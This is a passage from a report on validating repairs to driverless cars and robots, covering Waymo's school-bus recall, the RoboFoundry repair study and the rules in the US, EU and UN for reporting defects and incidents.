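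An improved capability has to work in cases that share the triggering condition, differ in other respects, and were not used to design the repair. For a car that passes stopped school buses, testers would vary the make of bus, its lights, the direction of approach, the weather and the traffic behind the car. The 3/*n* bound gives the number of cases they need. But if they choose every case to fit their diagnosis and the diagnosis is wrong, the test will be flawed as well as the repair. They should add encounters with stopped school buses picked at random from ordinary driving, and count every illegal pass, whatever they think caused it.

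Developers also have to look for regressions, which are failures that a change introduces in something that used to work. A drop in total failures can hide them. If the old version fails 30 of 1,000 recorded scenarios and the new one fails 25, the new version may have fixed 20 scenarios and broken 15 others, some of them more dangerous. Testers therefore have to compare the two versions scenario by scenario. They should look hardest at behaviour that relies on the changed component and at situations that call for the opposite response. For example, a car changed to wait longer for school buses might also wait when it should move out of an ambulance's way.

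### Cars that thought they were blocking the bus

Waymo's school-bus recall is a good test of these distinctions because cameras on the buses kept recording after the repair. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm (a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus).

In recall report 25E084, filed with NHTSA, Waymo traced the problem to a software release of 20 August 2025, which most of its cars received in mid-September. The cars already had features to keep them from impeding priority vehicles, including public and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

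This was a regression. After Waymo changed its prediction method, a courtesy feature that had apparently been harmless began sending cars past stopped buses. Tests of prediction alone might have missed the problem, because a new method can predict most road users' behavior better and still be wrong about a bus that is letting children off. To catch it, Waymo would have had to test the whole car beside a stopped bus.

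The first event that Waymo later tied to this behaviour happened on 22 September. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring. On the same day, in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, and then drove across its front and down its other side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened investigation PE25013 on 17 October, describes the car passing close to children who were getting off. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has said whether these were the same event.

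NHTSA had only one media report, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened. Waymo's engineers were meanwhile investigating a rise in the number of buses the cars passed, and identified the behaviour in October. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to send out a hotfix, a software change released ahead of the normal schedule. Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, after what it called "successful validation". It did not describe the validation, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests went beyond replaying known failures.

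On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. Her email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), cited 19 incidents recorded by the school district in Austin, Texas. Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025) that the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

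Under the new software, a car no longer prioritises moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo described this change of priorities but did not mention correcting the prediction that the car was in the way. If that description is complete, a car may still wrongly predict that it is blocking a bus, and could drive on as before if it recognises neither the lights nor the stop arm.

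### Violations after the remedy

Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. A contractor filters the footage, and the district's police decide what counts as a violation. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district complained of five violations after 5 November, when Waymo told it that the updates were in place. Those five violations do not clearly show that the repair failed, because some cars did not receive the hotfix until 17 November.

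Later violations are harder to explain away. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reported that the district had counted a 20th by 1 December. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists more on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Another followed on 14 January, and Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports one on 25 March. In Atlanta, the count rose from six in early December to nine by late January, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. None of these reports mentions a collision during a school-bus violation.

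In early December, Waymo and the district tested the software for four hours in a district car park, using two Waymo cars and seven district buses from different makers. Two or three more violations occurred after the test. The test could easily have gone well and still missed the problem. If a car fails in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, testers who make 100 approaches have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a failure.

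Ordinary driving provides far more encounters. Waymo says its fleet encounters school buses thousands of times a week. At 3,000 encounters a week, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean three illegal passes a week on average, so one week without any would support a claim that the rate had fallen below that. Waymo already tracked the rate closely enough to notice its rise in the autumn, so it could have found out within weeks how well the hotfix worked. It could also publish the rates from before and after the hotfix.

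The district also asked Waymo to restrict its cars' scope by keeping them off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days until the software worked. Waymo refused. A ban of more than eight hours a day is a severe restriction for a failure that may happen once in thousands of encounters. Some passengers would also have travelled instead with human drivers, who illegally pass school buses too. The district was issuing more than 7,000 violations a year to other vehicles. But Waymo could have offered a narrower restriction, such as routing cars away from bus stops when buses were scheduled to use them.

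Comparing Waymo with human drivers is harder than either side suggested. An assistant chief of the district's police said that about 98 per cent of drivers who received a violation in the first semester did not receive another. Waymo had received 24 violations by mid-January. Because the fleet runs one piece of software, it resembles a single driver who does not learn from a ticket, but it also meets many more buses than any one person does. A fair comparison would require the number of violations per encounter with a bus, which nobody has published for either group. Even if Waymo's rate were lower than the human one, that would not show that the repair had removed the deficiency.

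### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed PE25013 and opened a recall query, which investigates whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA had found that "a majority of incidents occurred after" Waymo finished installing the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, and the agency intends to identify the causes. A recall query can lead to another recall, but opening one does not mean that NHTSA has found that the remedy failed.

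NHTSA's statement is strong evidence that cars kept passing buses after the repair. It does not show that the repair had no effect, because there was much more time for incidents after the repair than before it. Suppose there were 40 incidents in the 10 school weeks before a repair and 60 in the 30 school weeks after it. Most of the incidents happened after the repair, but the weekly rate halved from four to two.

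Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the real rates are unknown because NHTSA keeps the totals confidential. Unlike NHTSA's count, the public tallies for Austin and Atlanta show more incidents before the remedy date (about 25) than after it (about ten). Either NHTSA has many later reports that the districts have not made public, or it counted incidents differently.

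The Straits Times reports that Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. If this is accurate, it is better evidence than the company's earlier assurances. Austin alone recorded at least six violations in the roughly 15 school weeks between the remedy date and 25 March. At that rate, it would have recorded about eight more in the 20 or so school weeks between then and Waymo's statement, so zero is unlikely to be luck.

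However, a citation requires a camera, a reviewer and a police decision, and not every city has Austin's cameras. Waymo also did not specify the improvements, which could include better software, new rules for its remote staff, or routes with fewer buses. The last of these would be a scope restriction. If the real improvement came in March, the November 2025 remedy was not enough by itself.

### The question a car asked in Austin

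The best account of any violation after the remedy is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which reconstructs the events of 12 January partly from video. The NTSB opened the investigation, HWY26FH007, in January 2026.

At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather and daylight, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and three other vehicles then passed the bus. The car sent a question to remote assistance, where people advise driverless cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. One more vehicle followed it.

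The agent's answer was wrong, and the car would probably have stayed where it was if the agent had answered "Yes". The wrong answer was therefore a cause, but not necessarily the only one. The car still needed to ask, even though the light was good and the bus in front of it had strobing lights and two stop arms. If it had recognised the signals with confidence, it might never have contacted the agent. Similarly, in the invented trip where a robot missed a green door and later planned a bad route, correcting either error would have been enough.

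A car should ask for help when it is unsure. Whether its uncertainty amounted to a perception deficiency depends on how often it is unsure about plainly visible signals, which the NTSB has not reported. Nor has the NTSB reported what the agent could see, how long the agent had to answer, or whether the car's own estimate favoured "yes" when it accepted the agent's "No". A March headline, School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), overstated the findings, because the investigators had not determined a probable cause. When the investigation opened, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that it could take 12 to 14 months.

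### Why the violations may have continued

Three explanations fit at least some of the public evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete diagnosis: cars still conclude that they are blocking the bus, in situations the hotfix does not cover | Waymo described a new priority, not a corrected prediction | Look for that conclusion in the logs of later violations |
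| A second deficiency that looks the same from outside, such as poor recognition of bus signals | Some violations do not fit the cause that Waymo reported | Check whether the car recorded the lights and stop arm as active |
| Mistakes by remote assistance | The agent's answer on 12 January | Check every later violation for a request and a reply |

Going by Waymo's own figures, its diagnosis seems never to have covered every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to the August release, all between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone had documented 19 violations by 20 November. Some of the other seven may have happened before most cars had the new software, since the district's count starts about a month earlier, in the first week of classes in August. Atlanta's count starts in May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta.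 What happens now?* (2025). If cars were passing buses before they had the new prediction method, they must also have had another fault.

The outward behaviour also varied. The recall describes cars that stopped, or began to stop, and then moved off. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said some cars did not stop at all. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes a video of 19 December in which a car appears to slow without stopping while an adult and a child cross in front of it. The car may have started to yield and then determined that it was in the way, which would fit the recall, or it may have failed to recognise the bus's signals.

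Waymo was looking into recognition by then. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that the company had met the district in December to review data on "various light patterns and conditions". Together with the car's question on 12 January, this makes a deficiency in perceiving bus signals plausible. But a company unsure of the cause would also collect such data.

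Remote assistance is the best documented explanation for one event, but no public evidence supports it for the others. Different violations may also have different causes. Records exist that could distinguish between these causes. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked for the software version in each incident, the planned paths, the predicted movements of everyone nearby, any exchange with remote staff, and an explanation of the car's decision. It also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. The request covered only the three years up to its own date, so it did not include the later violations.

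NHTSA defined the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle", which covers remote assistance. Changing the wording of the question the car sends to its remote staff, or the pictures they receive, is therefore also a repair that needs testing. Waymo could replay recorded encounters to staff who do not know the outcome and count their wrong answers. It could also keep the car stopped whenever the staff's reply conflicts with a stop arm visible in the camera image, and check how often that leaves a car stuck behind a parked bus.

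After the construction-zone recall of June 2026, Koopman, the safety engineer who wrote with Widen on the definition of safety, argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the repeated failures cast doubt on how the company validates quick fixes. He also asked whether a move to end-to-end learning had made fixes harder to get right. The school-bus record supports his doubt about validation, since the hotfix passed Waymo's tests but the violations continued. It doesn't show whether the tests were too few, too narrow, or aimed at the wrong cause.

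### RoboFoundry: checking a repair against other tasks

Robot researchers have tried to design repair processes that distinguish between correcting one failure and improving a capability. *RoboFoundry* (Liang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs a robot's software by editing the files around its central model, without retraining the model. These files include the model's instructions, its rules for storing and using memories, and its library of skills.

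When a robot fails, RoboFoundry attributes the failure to one of six capabilities: perceiving, reasoning, planning, saving a memory, retrieving it, or using it. The model then proposes an edit and tries the task again. If the robot succeeds, RoboFoundry has corrected one failure, and it keeps the edit for that task.

It then rewrites the edit as a general rule and checks the rule against other tasks on which it has already repaired a failure of the same capability. For each of these, the model receives the record up to the moment of failure and proposes a repair with the help of the new rule. The same model scores how well the proposal addresses the problem, and does the same for the repair that is known to have worked. With *N* such tasks:

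Δ = (1/*N*) Σ (score of the proposed repair − score of the repair that worked)

If Δ is zero or more, the rule becomes part of the general system. In one case, a simulated robot told to move a cleanser to the sofa kept trying to pick up the cleanser although the simulator reported that it was too far away. The new rules were to trust that report over how close an object looked, and to move closer before trying again. They did not mention cleansers or sofas, so they could help with other objects.

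Liang and colleagues tested the system on EmbodiedBench, a set of 1,128 simulated tasks. The system raised GPT-5.5's average success rate from 56.9 to 72.7 per cent and that of GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, from 71.9 to 78.0 per cent. A version that kept only the edits for single tasks reached 65.5 per cent with GPT-5.5, so the general rules added about 7 percentage points.

These scores include tasks that RoboFoundry used to make its repairs. On the benchmark's EB-Habitat part, GPT-5.5's overall score rose from 64.0 to 88.7 per cent, but the success rate was 74 per cent on 50 tasks that had been set aside and not used for repairs. The two sets of tasks may not be equally hard, but the gap suggests that a good part of the improvement did not carry over to new tasks.

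The detailed results also contain regressions, which the averages conceal.

| Model | Group of tasks | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Household, spatial relations | 32.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Household, spatial relations | 38.0 | 42.0 |
| GLM5.3-Flash | Household, long tasks | 64.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Household, long tasks | 62.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Manipulation, visual | 58.3 | 41.7 |
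| GLM5.3-Flash | Manipulation, visual | 72.2 | 47.2 |

Four of the five models got worse at the visual manipulation tasks, although all five improved at manipulation on average. Each group has only 36 to 50 tasks, so chance may account for some of the declines. But the method might miss a real decline, because it checks a new rule only against failures of the same capability. A rule that improves planning could make perception worse and still pass. GPT-6 Astra's low spatial score hardly changed, although the same weakness disappeared in another model.

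Another weakness of the check on other tasks is that the robot does not carry out the proposed repairs, even in simulation. The model that proposed them judges them by reading. If it misunderstood the failure, it may approve a repair based on the same misunderstanding. Running the repaired robot on those tasks would take longer but would give much stronger evidence.

In another set of simulated tasks, Liang and colleagues gave the repaired system the exact positions of objects, and its average success rate rose from 91.9 to about 98.7 per cent. They concluded that perception was still a bottleneck, so the edits had left part of the perception deficiency in place.

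With RoboFoundry, a real robot fitted nesting dolls together in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 3 of 10 without it. If RoboFoundry made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about 9 per cent of the time. The towel-folding results are more persuasive. After learning from failures with a blue towel, the robot folded green and pink towels of different shapes and materials in over 80 per cent of trials, compared with under 20 per cent without RoboFoundry. All of these tests measured task completion, so a repair that made the robot faster and more dangerous would have counted as an improvement.

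## What regulators must be told, and when

NHTSA learned from a news report that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses. Waymo's engineers were already investigating a rise in such events. The company had not necessarily broken a reporting rule, because its cars had hit nobody and it had not yet decided that the cars had a defect.

A duty to report is usually based on either an event or a deficiency. An event-based duty starts when something happens, normally a crash or an injury. A deficiency-based duty starts when a company learns or decides that its product is dangerous, whether or not it has hurt anyone.

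### Twelve near misses and a scrape

A hypothetical example shows how the two kinds of duty differ. An engineer at a robotaxi company reviews a month of logs and finds that the cars often fail to recognise people on crutches at dusk. Twelve times that month, a car passed within half a metre of such a person at more than 20 mph, and each time the person stopped or stepped back. Another car scraped a parked van that month, causing $1,500 of damage.

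Under the main event-based rule in the United States, the company must report the scrape but not the near misses. The regulator therefore learns about a dented van but not about a deficiency that will probably kill someone if the company doesn't fix it.

Event-based duties are still worth having because outsiders can check them. A crash usually leaves an injured person, an insurance claim or a police report, and the company doesn't need to know the cause before it files. A deficiency-based duty covers the twelve near misses, but it starts only when the company finds a deficiency, which a regulator can't see, so a company that never looks through its logs may have nothing to report.

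### The Standing General Order

The American event-based rule is NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021, which produced the crash reports that IIHS analysed. It applies to the companies it names. Under the third amendment, in force since June 2025, a company has five days, up from one, to report a serious crash if its ADS was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. Serious crashes include those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, involve a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. Lesser crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. The order also covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises, but only for serious crashes.

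A company must report a crash that its car may have contributed to, even if the car touched nothing. For example, it must report a crash in which its car brakes for no reason and the driver behind swerves into a lamp post. The requirement covers only crashes, so it doesn't apply when a car drives through a closed construction zone or passes a stopped school bus and nobody hits anything.

A report can arrive on time and still leave out the behaviour that matters most. After the Cruise collision of 2023, Cruise's early reports to NHTSA described the impact but not how the car then dragged the pedestrian. Another driver largely caused the first impact, but the dragging showed what Cruise's software did when it misjudged a collision. A reader of those early reports would therefore have looked for the wrong problem. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under a consent order in 2024.

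The order doesn't require companies to report the number of miles driven or of encounters with a given situation, so its reports alone aren't enough to calculate a crash rate.

### Five working days from a decision

Part 573 of NHTSA's regulations requires a manufacturer to report a defect within five working days of determining that it relates to safety. The manufacturer can send missing information later, so it may report before it has a remedy, as Waymo did with flooded roads. The defect itself triggers this duty, even if nobody has been hurt, as Waymo's recall over closed freeway lanes in November 2026 shows.

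Either the manufacturer or NHTSA can determine that a vehicle has a safety defect. The manufacturer is supposed to decide in good faith once it learns of a defect. If it doesn't, NHTSA can investigate, publish an initial decision, hear the company's reply and order a recall. That takes months or years, so the company nearly always makes the decision itself and largely controls when the five-day reporting period starts.

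In the school-bus case, Waymo decided to change the software nearly five weeks before it decided on a recall, and the time limit for reporting began only with the second decision. The gap does not prove bad faith, because engineers change driving software all the time and most changes do not correct a safety defect. But a company that can repair its whole fleet overnight has less reason to decide quickly whether the law requires a recall than one that needs owners to bring their cars to a garage.

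The law limits how long a company can put off deciding whether it has a defect to report. In 1983, early in the brake case that the government eventually lost, a federal judge held that a manufacturer cannot avoid the duty to report by declining to reach a conclusion. NHTSA therefore holds that the five days for reporting can start when a company should have recognised a defect. In 2014 General Motors paid $35 million for reporting faulty ignition switches late, years after some of its staff learned of the problem. It is much harder to prove when a company should have known about a tendency that appears in a few of every thousand encounters than about a faulty switch, which an engineer can take apart.

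NHTSA also collects early-warning data. Companies that make at least 5,000 cars a year send it quarterly counts of injury claims, field reports and complaints, which can be about near misses. Smaller manufacturers and most equipment makers send only claims and notices about deaths. A robotaxi company that owns its whole fleet has no outside owners to complain to it. Its closest equivalent to a customer complaint is a log entry, which it has no routine duty to send to NHTSA.

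A written threshold would make it harder to delay a report. A company could tell NHTSA in advance that illegally passing a bus more than a stated number of times per 10,000 encounters will count as a defect. The five days would then start when the measured rate exceeded that threshold. This would be a UL 4600 safety performance indicator with a legal consequence. Companies would be tempted to set high thresholds, but they would have to set them before knowing how their cars would perform.

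### What California adds

A company that tests driverless cars in California must report to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), within 10 days, any collision that damages property or injures someone, however slightly. A company with a permit to deploy its cars must also give the DMV a copy of any defect report on its automated driving technology that it files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The second duty is triggered by a deficiency rather than a collision, but it applies only once the company has filed with NHTSA.

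Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within days. Reporting still depends on an event, but the event no longer has to be a crash. If the school-bus violations had happened in California under this law, the DMV could have learned of each one for which an officer issued a notice. It would learn of a near miss with a person on crutches only if an officer saw it and could name the traffic law the car had broken.

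The revised rules the DMV proposed in April 2025 go further. They would require regular figures on hard braking, cars that stop and cannot continue, driving-system failures that affect how the car drives, and miles driven. Hard braking does not show that a car did anything wrong, since it may be the correct response to a child in the road. But a sudden rise in hard braking after a software update would give the department a reason to ask questions before anyone is hurt.

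### The UN regulations of 2026

Two new UN regulations combine event-based reporting with continuous checks on a manufacturer's safety case. UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185 have much the same technical content but belong to different treaties. The first comes under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States and China. A country that votes for such a regulation must put it through its own rule-making process but need not adopt it. The second comes under a 1958 agreement that does not include the United States. Its members approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals.

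WP.29, the UN forum that negotiates vehicle rules, adopted both in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which collects session records, lists the United States, China and the European Union among the twelve parties that voted for No. 26 on 24 June. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

Neither regulation binds manufacturers yet. The United Nations (2026), as depositary of the 1958 agreement, sent the draft of No. 185 to the treaty's members on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they will not yet apply it. UN News (2026) was wrong about No. 185 when it reported in June that entry into force was about a month away.

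The regulations differ from older vehicle rules in what a manufacturer must prove. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, Japan's delegate explained in March 2026 that the regulations rely less on tests with a pass mark than on the safety case, in-service reporting and the manufacturer's safety management system (its procedures for finding and controlling risks). In-service reports then show whether the safety case is still true. For example, if a manufacturer claimed that its cars detect when they leave their ODD, a car that kept driving outside it would be evidence against that claim.

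Under the January 2026 draft of the UNECE regulation, manufacturers must report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A status note in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* mentions separate templates for short-term and periodic reports. It also mentions guidance, still being prepared at the time, on measuring how cars operate outside their ODD and on cars that fail to reach a safe state when they should. An occurrence therefore need not be a crash, so these duties are broader than those in NHTSA's order.

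The reporting rules still have gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a July 2026 revision removed wording about where a car stops. The experts postponed the case of a car whose stopping place contributes to a collision to a later phase. A car that stops in front of a fire engine has arguably reached the state its designers intended, and there may be no requirement to report it.

A similar question is whether animals count as road users. Sentient Futures, an advocacy group, asked the experts to include them. The draft already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian behaviour, but some experts asked whether counting animals as road users would mean that a car had to respond to insects. The experts postponed the decision.

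The part of the guidance most useful for finding deficiencies may be a proposal, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, that manufacturers analyse every occurrence. The analysis would not have to end in a corrective action. A manufacturer that has analysed an event can't easily claim later that it did not know about it, so the event-based duty would help to trigger the deficiency-based one. Regulators should look most closely at the analyses that ended with no action. Many will be right, because another driver was to blame, but a company that wanted to avoid a recall would also take no action on cases that might require one.

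#### Warnings before a crash

The experts are also considering measurements that might reveal danger before a crash. A European Commission paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, reports tests of some of them on American recordings of human driving that include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision at current speeds scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that the measurement ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time.

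An alarm based on a single measurement, such as following distance, might catch 80 per cent of dangerous encounters and wrongly flag 20 per cent of the rest. That is good for one number, but it would make a poor trigger for an urgent report. If one encounter in 10,000 is dangerous, the alarm would go off about 2,000 times in those 10,000 encounters, and at most one alarm would be right. Such measurements belong in the periodic report, where a regulator can compare one software version with the next. They also come from human drivers, so they may be misleading for driverless cars. A driverless car may follow closely and safely because it reacts faster, or keep a generous distance from a vehicle and still not recognise a person on crutches.

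#### Causes that nobody can name

Some manufacturers may be unable to explain an occurrence even after analysing it. Japan warned the expert group in October 2026 that end-to-end driving systems make it hard to reproduce a failure and find its root cause. It proposed that the group identify the issues before considering new requirements. The tests for agents without separate modules would help, because a manufacturer could at least report which change to the scene made the failure disappear, even if it could not say which capability had failed.

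WP.29 is due to adopt the guidance in March 2027, about two months after No. 185 is likely to take effect, and proposals to amend the regulations can continue until January 2029. So the first manufacturers will probably fill in the templates differently.

### European approval and American recall

The European Union already has its own rules for fully automated vehicles in Regulation 2022/1426. Like the UN texts, the regulation covers a safety management system, traffic scenarios for testing, and in-use data that the manufacturer must report to the authority that approved the vehicle. Under the EU's general law on vehicle approval, a manufacturer must also inform the authorities immediately if its vehicle presents a serious risk, even if no accident has occurred.

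At first the EU allowed such vehicles only in small series, which for cars means up to 1,500 of a type each year. A 2026 act, also on EUR-Lex, begins to lift that limit, first for cars that park themselves in car parks, and adds technical requirements for them. Valet parking is a sensible place to start, because the cars are slow and their ODD is limited to a few buildings. Larger fleets will also make reports more informative, because a failure that occurs once in 100,000 parking manoeuvres could go unnoticed for years in a small fleet.

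A European authority assesses the manufacturer's safety case before the first vehicle goes on sale, so when a report comes in, it can look up which claim the event contradicts. NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale and has no safety case to compare with a Part 573 report. It therefore has to send the company questions to find out what the company believed about its cars, as it did in the school bus case.

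The American position could change slowly. The United States voted for No. 26, so it must consider the regulation. NHTSA is also revising its guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases, work zones, remote assistance and data reporting. The guidance is voluntary, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

### Robots outside the road rules

These vehicle rules do not cover a robot that carries pans in a kitchen or linen in a hospital. Other laws partly cover it, and who has to report depends on where the robot works and whom it hurts.

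| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer product law | Manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a defect could create a substantial hazard | 24 hours |
| US workplace safety rules | Employer | A worker's death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | 8 hours for a death, 24 hours for the rest |
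| EU Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Manufacturer | Reason to believe that a machine breaks the rules, if it also presents a risk | Immediately |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | A serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health, with a likely link to the system | 15 days, or 10 for a death |

American consumer law is stricter about home robots than Part 573 is about cars. The duty to report starts when a company has information that points to a hazardous defect, whether or not it has decided that one exists. If a company learned from its logs that its kitchen robot repeatedly set hot pans within a child's reach, it would have to report this to the Consumer Product Safety Commission even if no child had touched one. The company can investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days, and then has 24 hours to report.

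The Machinery Regulation is also deficiency-based. It should make some diagnoses easier, because where software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. However, the duty to inform the authorities applies only if the machine does not conform to the regulation. A manufacturer whose robot failed to recognise a glass door might argue that it need not report the failure because the robot met every applicable standard.

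Under Article 73 of the AI Act, an event triggers the duty to report, but the article does not yet bind any robot maker. The Act's duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or, for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, on 2 August 2028. European negotiators also sought to leave machinery mainly to the EU's separate machinery regulation, so many robots may never come under the article.

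The federal workplace reporting rule covers only employees. If a delivery robot knocks over a nurse and she is admitted to hospital overnight, her employer must report it within 24 hours. If the same robot knocks over a patient on crutches, the rule doesn't apply, and neither does consumer law if the manufacturer sells the robot only to hospitals. A near miss with either person goes unreported. A rule can cover near misses, since British employers must report certain dangerous occurrences that hurt nobody, such as the collapse of lifting equipment. But the British list is limited to mechanical and physical accidents and doesn't include a machine failing to notice someone.

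Pavement robots fall into much the same gap in the United States. They are not motor vehicles, their owners are usually businesses, and they mostly bump into members of the public. Cities can require reports as a condition of a permit, and could reasonably ask for near misses and distance travelled as well as injuries. Figures like these are needed to tell whether robots as a group are getting safer.

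### Whether to publish the diagnosis

A regulator may know much more than the public does. Companies that report crashes under the Standing General Order have been able to claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was inside its ODD, and the written account of what happened. In 2025 Tesla used this to withhold the accounts of its robotaxi crashes from the public, while Waymo's were published in full. A deficiency report can hardly do without two of these fields, and the account is usually the only one that describes what the car did.

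The best argument for publication is that companies share the same streets. If one company's cars misread a police officer's signals whenever a lorry hides the officer, publication would let the others recreate that scene on a test track the following week. Otherwise each company has to discover the problem for itself, possibly through a collision. Publication also helps people outside the industry check a repair. Austin's school district checked one using footage from its bus cameras, which showed that the violations continued, but without the diagnosis it couldn't show why.

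Companies reply that a good diagnosis reveals how the system works. In January 2022, Waymo sued California's DMV to stop it from releasing parts of the company's permit application, including details of how its cars handled certain driving conditions and how it analysed collisions. A state court sided with Waymo the next month. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, companies also no longer have to show that disclosure would cause them substantial competitive harm to keep information out of federal public-records releases. Their case is stronger if they normally keep the information private and the government has promised to do the same. There is also a security argument against disclosure, because someone could use a precise account of what a car fails to recognise to confuse it.

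A subtler objection is that publicity makes people write less down. A 2008 General Motors training presentation, which came to light through the 2014 settlement over ignition switches, told staff to avoid certain words in their reports and to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". A company that expects journalists and injured people's lawyers to see every internal diagnosis may stop asking its engineers for diagnoses, and Part 573 does little good if nobody in the company is willing to reach a conclusion.

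Aviation separates reporting from punishment. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes names before publishing anything. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within 10 days. This model suits driverless cars less well. There are so few companies that readers could often guess which one had filed a report about, for example, a robotaxi in a flood. A fleet also keeps running the deficient software, whereas a pilot's lapse is already over, so passengers have a stronger claim to know about the deficiency.

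American consumer law keeps companies' hazard reports too confidential. The Consumer Product Safety Commission generally needs a company's consent to release its report, unless the commission has taken formal action or agreed on a remedy with the company. A family could therefore own a robot for months without knowing that it misjudges stairs, even though the manufacturer and the commission both know.

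Regulators can avoid much of the conflict by separating the situation in which a deficiency appears from the mechanism that causes it. Another company, or a parent, needs to know the triggering condition, what the robot or vehicle did, how often it did so per encounter, and whether the repair passed its test. Companies can report all of that without revealing network weights, maps, training data or internal thresholds. Waymo's school-bus filing disclosed which priority had made its cars move off, and it is hard to see what a competitor could copy from that. For the few deficiencies that someone could exploit deliberately, the security risk justifies delaying disclosure until the repair is in place.

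In September 2026 the UN's working party on automated vehicles set up a task force on exchanging "scenario-relevant information". Companies could test their cars on a scenario in which a rival's car had failed, without learning what went wrong in the rival's software. But if only manufacturers and regulators share the information, the public will not learn the lessons of a failure.

### Software that the carmaker did not install

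All these duties assume that the system's maker can be identified. The company comma.ai sells a small unit with cameras and a computer, which owners mount on the windscreen and connect to their cars. The unit runs openpilot, the company's open-source software, which steers, accelerates and brakes hundreds of models from many carmakers while the driver watches the road. The investigation of openpilot in September 2026 raises the question of who must report a deficiency in software added after the car was sold.

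In 2016, NHTSA sent comma.ai questions about the safety of an earlier product, and the company's founder, George Hotz, cancelled the product instead of answering. A month later, comma.ai published the software for anyone to use.

US law defines "motor vehicle equipment" to include accessories and additions to a vehicle, and since 2016 NHTSA has interpreted this to include software sold separately. The company that makes such equipment must report its defects. Waymo also files as the maker of a driving system, not of the cars that carry it, so its recall numbers contain the letter E, for equipment. On this reading, comma.ai would have the same five working days as Waymo to report a defect.

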